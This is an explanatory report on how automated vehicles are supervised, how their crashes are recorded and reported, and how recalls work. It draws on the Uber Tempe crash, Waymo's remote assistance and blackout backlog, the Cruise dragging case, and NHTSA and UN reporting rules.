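| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected the woman in good time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it lost the evidence that she was crossing the road. Uber also hadn't designed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators routinely encountered them and trained for them.

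When the software finally registered an emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 43 mph. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared. At that rate, the car would have needed about 27 metres to stop. If an emergency called for harder braking, the software held back all braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added the delay because it worried false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres.

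The operator received no alert when that second began. When it ended, the software could brake hard only if this would prevent the collision altogether, not just to soften the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph. Braking at the limit from the start of that second would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph, but Uber also restricted how quickly braking could build up, so its software could not have slowed the car that much.

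Uber relied on the operator to handle such emergencies. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and a camera recorded her looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up again with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and respond in time.

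The agency concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS. It found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its operators and a lack of measures against inattention. The other contributing factors it listed were that the pedestrian, who was impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk and that Arizona's oversight of testing was insufficient.

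The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the death, but Uber disabled it whenever the ADS was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided a collision in 17 of them and slowed the car to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so they may overstate how well the system works, but a British testing organisation got similar results with a real Volvo and a dummy.

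### Why attention fades when failures are rare

NTSB called the Tempe operator's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people monitor a machine less carefully, usually because it seldom fails. The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. NTSB cited studies of air traffic control, simulated industrial plants and other settings, and concluded that people are very poor at watching automation for failures, especially when failures are rare. The studies date from 2010 or earlier, but NTSB had since found similar over-reliance in two crashes of cars with driver assistance.

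Better software can therefore make a supervised car less safe. Suppose a test car makes one dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and its supervisor catches 99% of them, so one goes uncaught every 100,000 miles. Engineers then improve the software so that it makes one mistake every 10,000 miles. At an average of 20 mph, the supervisor now waits 500 hours between mistakes, or about three months of full-time work. If the supervisor now catches only 80% of them, one goes uncaught every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

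Uber had made its operators' job harder. Until autumn 2017, it put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. The cars had cameras facing the operator, but managers rarely reviewed the recordings, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Even so, they found 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones in less than a year. Uber returned to two people per car after the crash.

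The Tempe crash is an extreme example because the safety driver was streaming a show, which is a deliberate breach of the rules. Regular checks of the recordings could well have caught this, but they would be much less likely to catch a safety driver who looks at the road while thinking about something else.

### Why disengagement rates mislead

When a safety driver takes over, the event can become evidence about the software. California used to require companies testing self-driving vehicles to report their mileage and disengagements every year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement meant a deactivation of automated driving after the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. A ranking of the companies by miles per disengagement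 would have been a poor guide to their safety.

Disengagement rates are hard to compare between companies, partly because companies choose where they drive. Suppose that the same software has one disengagement every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and one every 1,000 miles downtown. A company that does 90% of its driving in the suburbs and the rest downtown will report one disengagement about every 5,300 miles. If it does 90% of its driving downtown and the rest in the suburbs, it will report one about every 1,100 miles, and its software will look almost five times worse because it tested on harder streets.

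Companies also decide when their drivers should take over. A cautious company might tell drivers to brake at the first doubt, so that many of its disengagements are cases the car would have handled. Another company could report fewer disengagements by telling drivers to wait longer, which would make its testing more dangerous. The California DMV said the reports had not provided "meaningful safety insights", and that it abolished them partly because they included precautionary and routine takeovers.

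The rate also depends on how alert the supervisors are. A driver who overlooks an error does not take over, so the error is not counted if the car hits nothing. Inattentive supervision can therefore make a company's software look better.

The disengagement reports covered only vehicles under testing permits. Companies need a deployment permit to charge passengers, so California received no such reports for Waymo's paid trips.

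### What California requires instead

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV approved new rules that replace disengagement reports with four kinds of data. Some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the coming months, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

| Data | What counts | Permits covered |
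|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilisations | A driverless vehicle stops in a travel lane, cannot continue, and needs someone to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| System failures | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the ADS from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Hard braking | The vehicle brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a limit of 35 mph or more | Testing only |
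| Mileage | Total miles travelled | Testing and deployment |

The DMV used to learn of stranded robotaxis only from the news and social media. Companies must now file immobilisation reports that include how long each vehicle was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether several of their vehicles were stuck at the same time. The DMV can restrict a company's fleet if the problems are serious enough. But the definition of immobilisation appears to leave out a robotaxi that waits ten minutes for remote advice and then drives away by itself.

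The system-failure reports should contain fewer false alarms than the old disengagement reports, but they may miss more real errors. In Tempe, the ADS reported no sensor or system failures during the trip. If an alert operator had braked for the woman, that would have counted as a disengagement under the old rules. Under the new rules, the company would have to decide whether the software had malfunctioned when it misclassified a pedestrian, even though every part worked as built. The definition of a malfunction includes degraded performance, so it might cover this case, but a company could reasonably argue otherwise. The operator's braking would probably not count as hard braking, since that category covers only vehicles in autonomous mode.

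### A remote-assistance request, from car to assistant and back

A driverless car has no safety driver, and a remote assistant does not usually watch it continuously. Instead, the car can request help, for example when it comes to an unusual road closure. Waymo's letter to Markey describes how these requests work.

1. The ADS sends a request to an operations centre. The signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to reach staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds to reach staff in the Philippines.
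2. Software assigns the request to a free assistant with the right certification.
3. The assistant reviews the situation and answers, perhaps by suggesting a path around the closure.
4. The ADS checks the suggestion against its current surroundings. It may delay or reject the path, for example because a cyclist is about to ride into it.
5. The assistant returns to a pool and waits for the next request, which may come from a different car.

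Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds" but gives no exact figure. The ADS keeps driving in the meantime and usually resolves the problem before the answer arrives.

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). Roughly half work in the Philippines, and a specialised team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police.

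In *Remote Back Seat Operators*, Markey's staff compared transmission delays at several companies. Typical one-way delays ranged from 100 to 300 milliseconds, and the worst case at May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, was 500 milliseconds. The staff cite research suggesting that remote driving can become dangerous at 300 milliseconds, and note that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. For assistance, the time a person takes to answer matters much more than the transmission delay. At 40 mph, a car travels 4.5 metres in 250 milliseconds but almost 180 metres in ten seconds. A remote assistant therefore cannot prevent an imminent collision, and Waymo does not intend its cars' requests for assistance to serve that purpose.

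All seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of its ADS, because many requests need no answer. This is a fair point about driving ability, but outsiders cannot work out how close the service is to being overloaded without the number.

Remote assistance can also miss dangerous errors. If the ADS misinterprets a scene with high confidence, nothing prompts it to request help. When it does request help, the assistant may give the wrong answer. Markey's staff cite an NTSB investigation of a Waymo robotaxi that illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. A car can reject a path if its sensors detect something in the way, but it may have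 no independent way to check the answer to a question it could not resolve itself.

### Passengers as an alarm

Passengers may notice a problem that the ADS has not detected, such as smoke in the cabin or a police officer shouting at the car. Since 2018, California has required driverless vehicles to have a link that lets passengers and remote staff talk. Riders in Tesla's robotaxis can request help and then speak to an operator. Under the new rules, remote assistants must be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop, so they can act on a passenger's warning even though they cannot drive the car.

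If a passenger takes 30 seconds to reach someone and explain the problem, a car going 30 mph travels 400 metres in that time. Passengers also have less reason than a safety driver to watch the road, and many will be looking at their phones. Many trips have no passenger. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, only 32.3 million of them with passengers.

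### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a power failure knocked out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco, according to Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025). Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote assistant before they cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) claims that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that the delayed answers added to the congestion.

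The Assembly's paper reports that Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Some of these stops may have had other causes, such as ordinary traffic jams. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the robotaxis leave the streets.

A small example shows how such a backlog can develop. It assumes 800 cars and 20 assistants, which is close to Waymo's overall ratio in February 2026. The other numbers are invented. Each request takes an assistant 30 seconds, so the 20 assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car sends one request an hour, or about 13 a minute across all the cars, and hardly any car has to wait.

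During an outage, suppose that each moving car reaches a dark signal every two minutes and requests confirmation at one signal in five. It then sends a request every ten minutes. The 800 cars initially send 80 requests a minute, twice what the assistants can handle. The queue grows until about 400 cars are standing still, because the 400 that are still moving send only 40 requests a minute. The average time from request to answer is then

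*W* = *N*/*C* − *Z* = 800/40 − 10 = 10 minutes

where *N* is the number of cars, *C* the number of requests that the assistants can answer per minute, and *Z* the average number of minutes that a car drives between requests. Half the fleet is blocking the streets although every car is following its instructions and every assistant is working at full speed. Doubling the number of assistants, halving the rate of requests or removing half the cars would each eliminate most of the wait.

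Real conditions were worse in at least two ways. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis blocked others. Answering one car's request might therefore not free it until another had moved. The outage also disrupted mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and extra assistants cannot help a car that has no connection to them. Waymo says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact, but this is difficult on a gridlocked street.

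Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. The queue example supports his view, since occasional requests for confirmation are harmless until hundreds of cars send them at once. But the software also determines how often the cars need confirmation. During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reports. It later updated the software to give the cars more information about regional power failures.

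Zoox tries to prevent overload by monitoring how busy its remote staff are. If necessary, it brings in more people, transfers requests to another centre or makes fewer robotaxis available. This should work well when demand rises gradually. In a city-wide power cut, Zoox would have much less time to react, and the cars already on the road would still need somewhere to go.

California's new rules address the 53-minute hold by requiring companies to run a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds, with staff who know the vehicle's situation. These provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. The 30-second limit does not cover requests from the cars, so a company could meet it while hundreds of its robotaxis were still waiting for remote assistance.

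## Crash recording and mandatory reporting

When the software, its monitors and the people supervising them all fail to prevent a crash, a good record of it may help prevent the next one. How much it helps depends largely on what the car recorded, who can read the data, and whether the company has to report the crash.

### What the car records

Most new cars have an event data recorder, usually in the computer that controls the air bags. It continually overwrites its data and saves the last few seconds when it detects a crash. Recorders that follow the long-standing US standard save speed, accelerator and brake data for the five seconds before impact, sampled twice a second. They also save the change in speed during the impact. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule to extend the pre-crash record in future vehicles to 20 seconds, sampled ten times a second.

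These recorders were designed for collisions between vehicles, and they can miss a pedestrian altogether. Under the US standard, a recorder has to save data if the car's speed changes by about 5 mph within 150 milliseconds or an air bag deploys. If a car of mass *M* travelling at speed *v* hits a stationary person of mass *m* and carries them along, the car's speed falls by

Δ*v* = *v* × *m*/(*M* + *m*)

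A 2,000-kilogram car travelling at 20 mph slows by about 0.7 mph when it hits a 70-kilogram person. The impact could kill the person without triggering the recorder to save anything.

UN rules add a "data storage system for automated driving", which mainly records who or what was driving. The UN's older regulation for Level 3 lane-keeping systems requires a time-stamped entry whenever the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre or suffers a severe failure. The storage must have room for 2,500 entries. Investigators can use these entries to determine whether the driver or the system was in control at the moment of impact, but not why the system failed to brake.

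To find out why a self-driving car crashed, an investigator needs the company's own logs, which may hold camera and lidar recordings, the software's classification of each object, and the paths it planned. The second-by-second account of Uber's crash in Tempe came from such logs. Newer designs may leave less to examine, because a single network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may never produce a label such as "bicycle" to record. In October 2026, Japan warned a UN working group that such systems make it difficult to find the root cause of an accident, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

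| Record | What it preserves | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Speed, pedals and force of impact over a few seconds | In the US, the vehicle's owner, and others with the owner's consent, a court order or another legal ground |
| Data storage system for automated driving | Times at which automated driving began, ended, asked for help or failed | Authorities and others whom national law allows |
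| Company logs | Sensor data, classifications, planned paths, messages to remote staff | The company, and investigators who obtain them from it |

A robotaxi usually belongs to the company that runs it, so in the United States the company controls both the event data recorder and the logs. To get data from either, an injured pedestrian would have to go through the company, an investigator or a court.

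### What companies must report to NHTSA

NHTSA used to learn of serious crashes mostly from manufacturers' quarterly reports. These reports did not identify vehicles with automated driving, and they included a death only if somebody had already claimed that a defect was involved, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. Companies that operated self-driving vehicles without manufacturing them did not have to report. In June 2021, NHTSA issued a Standing General Order to fill these gaps. The order now requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes on public roads. It does not apply to private owners or independent dealers.

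The current version, the Third Amended Standing General Order, took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers ADS and Level 2 driver assistance, and it applies if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until the crash was over. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software handed control to a human one second before the impact. The window also brings in some crashes in which a human had been driving for most of the 30 seconds. NHTSA also counts failed attempts to switch the system on, because a driver who wrongly believes the car is steering itself may crash as a result.

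A car can be involved in a reportable crash without touching anything. Suppose a robotaxi brakes hard for a plastic bag, and the driver behind swerves into a parked van. The robotaxi counts as involved if it contributed to the collision, or if someone alleges it did.

The deadline runs from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash. Notice can come from the car's data, a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story. The company has to report the crash even if it disputes the facts or has not checked them.

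| Crash with the system engaged | Order of April 2023 | Order since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital for treatment | One day, with an update within ten days | Five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | One day if involved, with an update within ten days | Five days if struck |
| Air bag deploys | Five days | Five days |
| Vehicle towed away, ADS | Five days | Five days |
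| Vehicle towed away, driver assistance | Five days | No report |
| Any lesser ADS crash | The 15th of the next month | The 15th of the next month, if the property damage meets the test below |

What happens to any vehicle or person in the crash can trigger a five-day report. If a robotaxi pushes another car into a wall and that car's air bag deploys, the robotaxi company has five days to report the crash, even if the robotaxi is barely damaged. The time allowed for a monthly report depends on when in the month the company learns of the crash. A company that learns of a scrape on 1 March has until 15 April, or 45 days, while one that learns of it on 31 March has 15 days.

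A crash now belongs in a company's monthly report only if the company reasonably expects property damage to exceed $1,000. Crashes with less damage must still be reported if the ADS vehicle was the only vehicle involved or if it struck another vehicle or object. Companies therefore no longer have to report minor bumps in which another vehicle hits the robotaxi, often while the robotaxi is standing still. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) acknowledges that automated driving can contribute to a crash even when the vehicle is stationary, for example if it has stopped somewhere unexpected, but argues that reports of minor bumps seldom lead to anything.

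Companies no longer have to report some minor injuries either. The monthly reports originally covered personal injury as well as property damage (NHTSA, 2021). Now, if a driver bumps into the back of a robotaxi and causes $800 of damage, and a passenger has a sore neck for a week but does not go to hospital, the company does not have to report the crash.

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully faces civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

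### Four events under the order

The table shows how the order applies to four events involving a driverless robotaxi. In the last two, the car touches nothing and no one else crashes because of it.

| Event | Is it a crash under the order? | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The robotaxi hits and injures a pedestrian | Yes | Within five days |
| It scrapes a parked car and causes $400 of damage | Yes | By the 15th of the next month, because it struck another vehicle |
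| It illegally passes a stopped school bus | No | None |
| It drives into a closed freeway lane | No | None |

Slightly different facts would change these results. If another driver had scraped the stationary robotaxi and caused the same $400 of damage, nobody would have to report it. If the robotaxi in the closed lane had hit and broken a traffic cone, the company would have to report the crash, however little the cone cost. Driving past a school bus while a child is crossing is far more dangerous than breaking a cone, but the order requires no report unless there is an impact.

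Some of the 14 comments that NHTSA received in 2026 proposed wider reporting. NHTSA refused to add near misses because of the extra work for companies. The objection has some merit, since a company would have to define a near miss and then search millions of miles of driving for examples. However, illegally passing a school bus is much easier to define, and the order could list a few such violations without covering every near miss.

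NHTSA can still learn of such events from complaints, news stories and local officials. In July 2026, it warned developers about a pattern of driverless vehicles entering emergency scenes and blocking ambulances, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). Much of this behaviour would involve no crash. These sources work best when the failure happens in front of someone likely to complain, such as a firefighter or school-bus driver.

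### Why NHTSA gave up the one-day rule

Under the one-day rule, companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays to file reports, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Companies also complained that reports written so quickly were more likely to contain errors. NHTSA added that most companies contact it directly after a particularly serious crash, without waiting for the deadline.

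The longer deadline and the other changes reduced the estimated annual work from 31,319 hours to 19,208. Companies no longer have to confirm each month that they had no crashes, and two companies generally no longer have to report the same crash separately. NHTSA says duplicate reports had sometimes caused confusion.

The case for a five-day deadline is fairly strong if the regulator would not have acted sooner anyway. But waiting becomes riskier as the fleet grows. Waymo claims half a million trips a week, which is nearly 290,000 in four days, all with much the same software. In an emergency, NHTSA would rely on a voluntary phone call, and on the caller to mention the important facts.

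NHTSA expects about 5,400 ADS crash reports a year, roughly half within the five-day limit, and another 3,700 on driver assistance. Staff could not investigate every crash in depth, so the reports mainly help them choose which ones to look into.

### Crashes the company never hears about

The order may define notice broadly, but it does not require a company to look for crashes. In *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Consumer Reports objects that a manufacturer can collect driving data to improve its product without setting up a way to learn of crashes. It cites an investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later, and of the other when federal investigators contacted it after a month. Ford had never intended its data programmes to detect reportable crashes.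 Consumer Reports wants companies to be required to identify and report crashes wherever they have the technical means to do so.

NHTSA replied that "notice" already includes information from any source in any form. This does not really answer the objection, which is about companies that receive no information because they have not arranged to receive it.

Differences in data collection also distort comparisons. Suppose one manufacturer's driver-assistance system is in use during 100 serious crashes and the company learns of 90, while another's is in use during 200 and the company learns of 40. The second manufacturer will report fewer than half as many crashes despite having twice as many. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns about this problem and says the reports should not be assumed to represent all crashes.

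The problem is much smaller for robotaxis. The operating company owns the cars and receives detailed data from them, and passengers can usually contact its staff. The company would find it hard to claim that it had not heard of a serious crash, but it could more easily miss light contact with a cyclist who rode away.

### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, with the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number removed. Companies can ask it to treat three fields as confidential:

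- the version of the automated system
- whether the car was inside its ODD
- the narrative, which describes what happened before, during and after the crash

The company has to justify each confidentiality request, and NHTSA withholds the information until its chief counsel decides. NHTSA's own staff can read everything in the meantime, so they can still detect a defect. Redaction mainly affects outsiders. A researcher might learn that a car struck a cyclist on a dry road in March, but not whether the cyclist had come out from behind a lorry or had been in plain view for ten seconds.

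Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details are trade secrets but argues that the circumstances of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. The dispute continues. In November 2026, Hill and Parkinson described fatal crashes in which a Tesla driver-assistance system was reportedly engaged, in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, and questioned how much the public could learn from the redacted records.

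Companies do not have to report their mileage or how many cars they operate, which is another obstacle for outsiders. In 2026, NHTSA declined to require these figures because it uses the order to give early warning of defects, not to rank companies.

### The order's status in late 2026

The reporting duty lasts three years from the latest amendment, dated 24 April 2025, so it will end in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it. In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order unchanged and asked the White House budget office to renew its approval for collecting the information. Federal agencies need this approval under a law that limits paperwork.

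NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It announced this before the 2025 amendment, and the law firm Honigman reported at the time that the proposal might cover more kinds of incident and require companies to report fleet sizes and mileage. In May 2026, NHTSA still described the rule as planned. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a summary from 19 November, includes a proposal on lights for self-driving vehicles but not this rule, so NHTSA had probably not published a draft by then.

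In July 2026, the US transport secretary, Sean Duffy, asked Congress for mandatory safety management systems and national data sharing, along with measures to speed up the deployment of self-driving vehicles.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary. The driverless car braked too late to make much difference, hit her at about 19 mph and stopped with her underneath.

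Cruise's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software was designed to pull over after some kinds of collision to clear the road, and it did so. The car dragged the woman about 6 metres, reaching more than 7 mph, before it stopped again. She was seriously injured. According to Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to analyse the crash, her legs were visible to a camera on the side of the car throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not identify them as part of a person or track them.

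Another driver mainly caused the first impact, and a human at the wheel of the robotaxi might well have hit her too. The dragging was a separate failure. A human driver would almost certainly have noticed the collision and got out to look before moving the car.

The Cruise staff who met NHTSA and the California DMV the next day already knew about the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise later hired to investigate its conduct, found that the staff had intended to rely on a video of the whole event to show it. Poor internet connections probably prevented officials from seeing all of the video clearly, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed. The DMV said the footage it saw had ended when the car first stopped. It learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full video on 13 October.

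The order also required Cruise to send NHTSA a written report, at the time within one day. Cruise filed the report on time but did not mention the dragging, either there or in the update due within ten days. Meanwhile, Cruise showed journalists a shorter clip that ended before the car moved off again.

| Date | Authority | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | California DMV | Suspension of Cruise's permits for driverless vehicles, over both safety and misrepresentation |
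| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 for withholding information |
| September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million for incomplete reports, and closer supervision for at least two years |
| November 2024 | US Department of Justice | $500,000 for a false report, in an agreement that suspended prosecution for three years |

The payments totaled about $2.1 million, a small sum compared with the billions General Motors had spent on Cruise. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise halted driverless operations across the country, its chief executive resigned, and in December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis. In November 2023, Cruise had recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a similar collision. It estimated that, without the change, a similar collision that risked serious injury might happen once every 10 million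 to 100 million miles.

### What a self-report leaves out

NHTSA's reporting deadline did little to help in the Cruise case. The company filed its report within a day but left out the most important fact. A five-day limit would have given its staff more time to write a complete account, but they already knew that fact when they wrote the first report.

Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise had hired, blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them. That relationship is a reason for some caution, but careless omission is plausible in a company under pressure. Cruise later admitted in its agreement with the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Whether an omission is careless or deliberate, the regulator is in much the same position, because its description of the crash comes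 from the company with the most to lose from it.

The incentive to leave something out can be written as a simple inequality. If disclosure would cost a company *D*, the sanction for concealment is *S*, and the probability of discovery is *q*, then concealment costs less on average when

*qS* < *D*

If disclosing a fault would lead to a suspension costing $20 million, and concealment has a 10% chance of being discovered, the sanction would have to exceed $200 million to remove the incentive to conceal. That is more than the order's maximum penalty. A regulator that can withdraw permits, as California's can, may be able to impose a loss of that size. It can also raise the chance of detection by checking more reports against the recordings.

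Discovery was fairly likely in San Francisco, where firefighters had to free the woman from under the car. NHTSA says it checks police reports, news stories and complaints to see whether companies are reporting the crashes they should. These checks are a good way to find a missing report of a serious crash, but a missing detail is harder to find, particularly when it concerns what the software did and only the company has the logs.

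In 2026, NHTSA rejected proposals for independent verification of the reports, arguing that verification would delay them and that it wants to hear of alleged crashes while the evidence is fresh. Avoiding delay is a good reason not to verify a report before the company files it, but a weaker reason not to check the full recording afterwards, at least when someone has been seriously hurt. NHTSA can already request recordings when it investigates, but it has to suspect a problem first.

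A company could still easily leave the dragging out of a report today, because it happened after the impact and so belongs mainly in the narrative. If Cruise had included it there, it could also have asked NHTSA to withhold that part from the public.

### Reporting under the UN rules

Outside the United States, more countries will probably rely on the UN rules adopted in June 2026, UN Regulation No. 185 and its counterpart, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Their in-service monitoring and reporting provisions require a manufacturer to monitor how its ADS performs after sale and to report safety-relevant events, called occurrences. Their aim is broader than NHTSA's, because a manufacturer is also supposed to analyse occurrences and use the results to update the system, as part of the safety management system that authorities audit.

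The rules define "critical occurrences", set thresholds for reportable occurrences, and have separate categories for systemic problems. A single violent crash could meet a threshold, but a systemic problem may become visible only when someone looks at many minor events together.

The boundaries between these classes are still unsettled. At a meeting of the responsible working group in Sydney in October 2026, the United Kingdom pointed out that the definition of a critical occurrence contradicts itself. It also asked how the thresholds and the systemic categories interact, and noted that the reporting templates divide a vehicle into damage areas in conflicting ways. With such problems, two manufacturers could read the same definition differently, and one might report an event that the other leaves out.

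One of the thresholds is based on Δ*v*, the change in a vehicle's speed during an impact. A car can measure this without human judgement, but a collision with a pedestrian hardly changes the car's speed, as the calculation for the event data recorder showed, so the rules need other criteria to identify such collisions. The United Kingdom questioned whether the threshold suits motorcycles and other light vehicles, and the European Commission proposed setting values for every category of vehicle that the rules cover.

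The Commission's other proposals would change who reports, what they report and what happens next:

- objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence
- a clearer division of duties between the manufacturer and the company that operates the vehicles
- confidentiality rules for sharing reports
- an explicit link from reported problems to corrective action and a review of the vehicle's approval
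- a recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, such as the one in San Francisco in December 2025

The link to corrective action may be the most valuable of these, because a report could go unread if no authority has to act on it.

Another British paper covered what happens after a vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition, including what it should record and report from then on. In the Cruise crash, for example, a record that ended when the car first stopped would have omitted the dragging, just as the clip for journalists did. The United Kingdom also noted that the data storage system does not have to record when someone disables the ADS remotely.

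None of these changes was in force by the end of the meeting. They were candidates for a second phase of work, which the group planned to begin in The Hague in December 2026 and continue until 2028.

The Commission also wants manufacturers to monitor "leading" indicators, which give warning before anyone is hurt. It presented research on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large American study of ordinary drivers. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.88, and time to collision with an AUC of 0.83 (random guessing scores 0.5). A manufacturer could count close calls by computing either measure from data its cars already collect. Neither measure would flag a robotaxi for passing a stopped school bus if the road ahead of the robotaxi was clear.

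## Defect investigations, recalls and the school-bus case

No rule requires a company to report when its robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anything. In 2025, NHTSA learned of one such case from a television station. The agency handled it through its defect investigation process, which is much older than self-driving vehicles and usually deals with faults such as weak brakes or leaking fuel tanks.

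### From a signal to a recall

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation looks for signs of safety defects in drivers' complaints, press reports, crash reports, manufacturers' filings and letters from local officials. If it finds any, the case can go through five steps.

1. In a preliminary evaluation, investigators question the manufacturer and look for similar incidents.
2. In an engineering analysis, they study the suspected defect in more depth, often by testing vehicles or parts, and estimate how common and how dangerous it is.
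3. If the evidence is strong, NHTSA asks the manufacturer for a recall. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can order one after hearing its objections, and the manufacturer can challenge the order in court.
4. The manufacturer files a recall report, which describes the defect, the affected vehicles and the remedy.
5. If problems continue, NHTSA can open a recall query to investigate whether the remedy was adequate.

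Few cases go through all five steps, because a manufacturer can file a recall at any time and nearly always does before NHTSA orders one. Waymo filed its school-bus recall during the preliminary evaluation, so there was no engineering analysis.

An evaluation depends heavily on the manufacturer's answers. In NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), investigators asked Waymo how often each car encountered a stopped school bus and how the company first learned of each incident. They also demanded video of each violation, starting 30 seconds before it and ending 30 seconds after. A company that does not answer fully risks the same daily fines as one that fails to report a crash.

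### When driving behaviour is a safety defect

US law requires a recall for a defect that creates an "unreasonable risk" of crashes, or of death or injury in a crash. Courts have interpreted this to require more than a trivial number of failures, though fewer are needed when the consequences are severe.

Driving an ordinary car past a school bus's extended stop arm is the driver's offence and has nothing to do with the car's design. A robotaxi's driving is part of how the vehicle performs, so the same act can be evidence of a defect. A traffic violation is not automatically a defect, because some violations, such as stopping slightly over a white line, usually pose negligible risk.

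It is less clear whether a risk can be unreasonable if human drivers create a greater one. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses. Suppose human drivers illegally pass one stopped bus in 100, and a robotaxi fleet passes one in 500. The fleet commits the violation a fifth as often, but if every case comes from one programming mistake that engineers can correct in two weeks, there is little excuse for not correcting it. The human rate matters more for deciding whether to take the cars off the road until the mistake is fixed, since human drivers would replace some of them.

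### A recall when one company owns every car

In an ordinary recall, the manufacturer writes to the owners, who must take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. Waymo owned all 3,067 vehicles in its school-bus recall and had updated them all before it filed the recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account of the defect, therefore lists no owners to notify and no dealers.

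Such a recall still creates a public record of the cause, the software versions affected and the date of the remedy. NHTSA can compare that date with the dates of new incidents. However, the legal deadline for filing generally runs from the company's decision that a safety defect exists. A company that can update its cars remotely may correct the software first and make that decision later. On 30 October 2025, Waymo decided to deploy its fix, and on 2 December, 33 days later, it decided to conduct a recall.

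| Date | What happened | Who noticed or acted | Days since 22 September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A robotaxi drives around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's first known event of this kind is on the same day | A television station, and Waymo's field monitoring | 0 |
| 17 October 2025 | Preliminary evaluation opens | NHTSA, after a press report | 25 |
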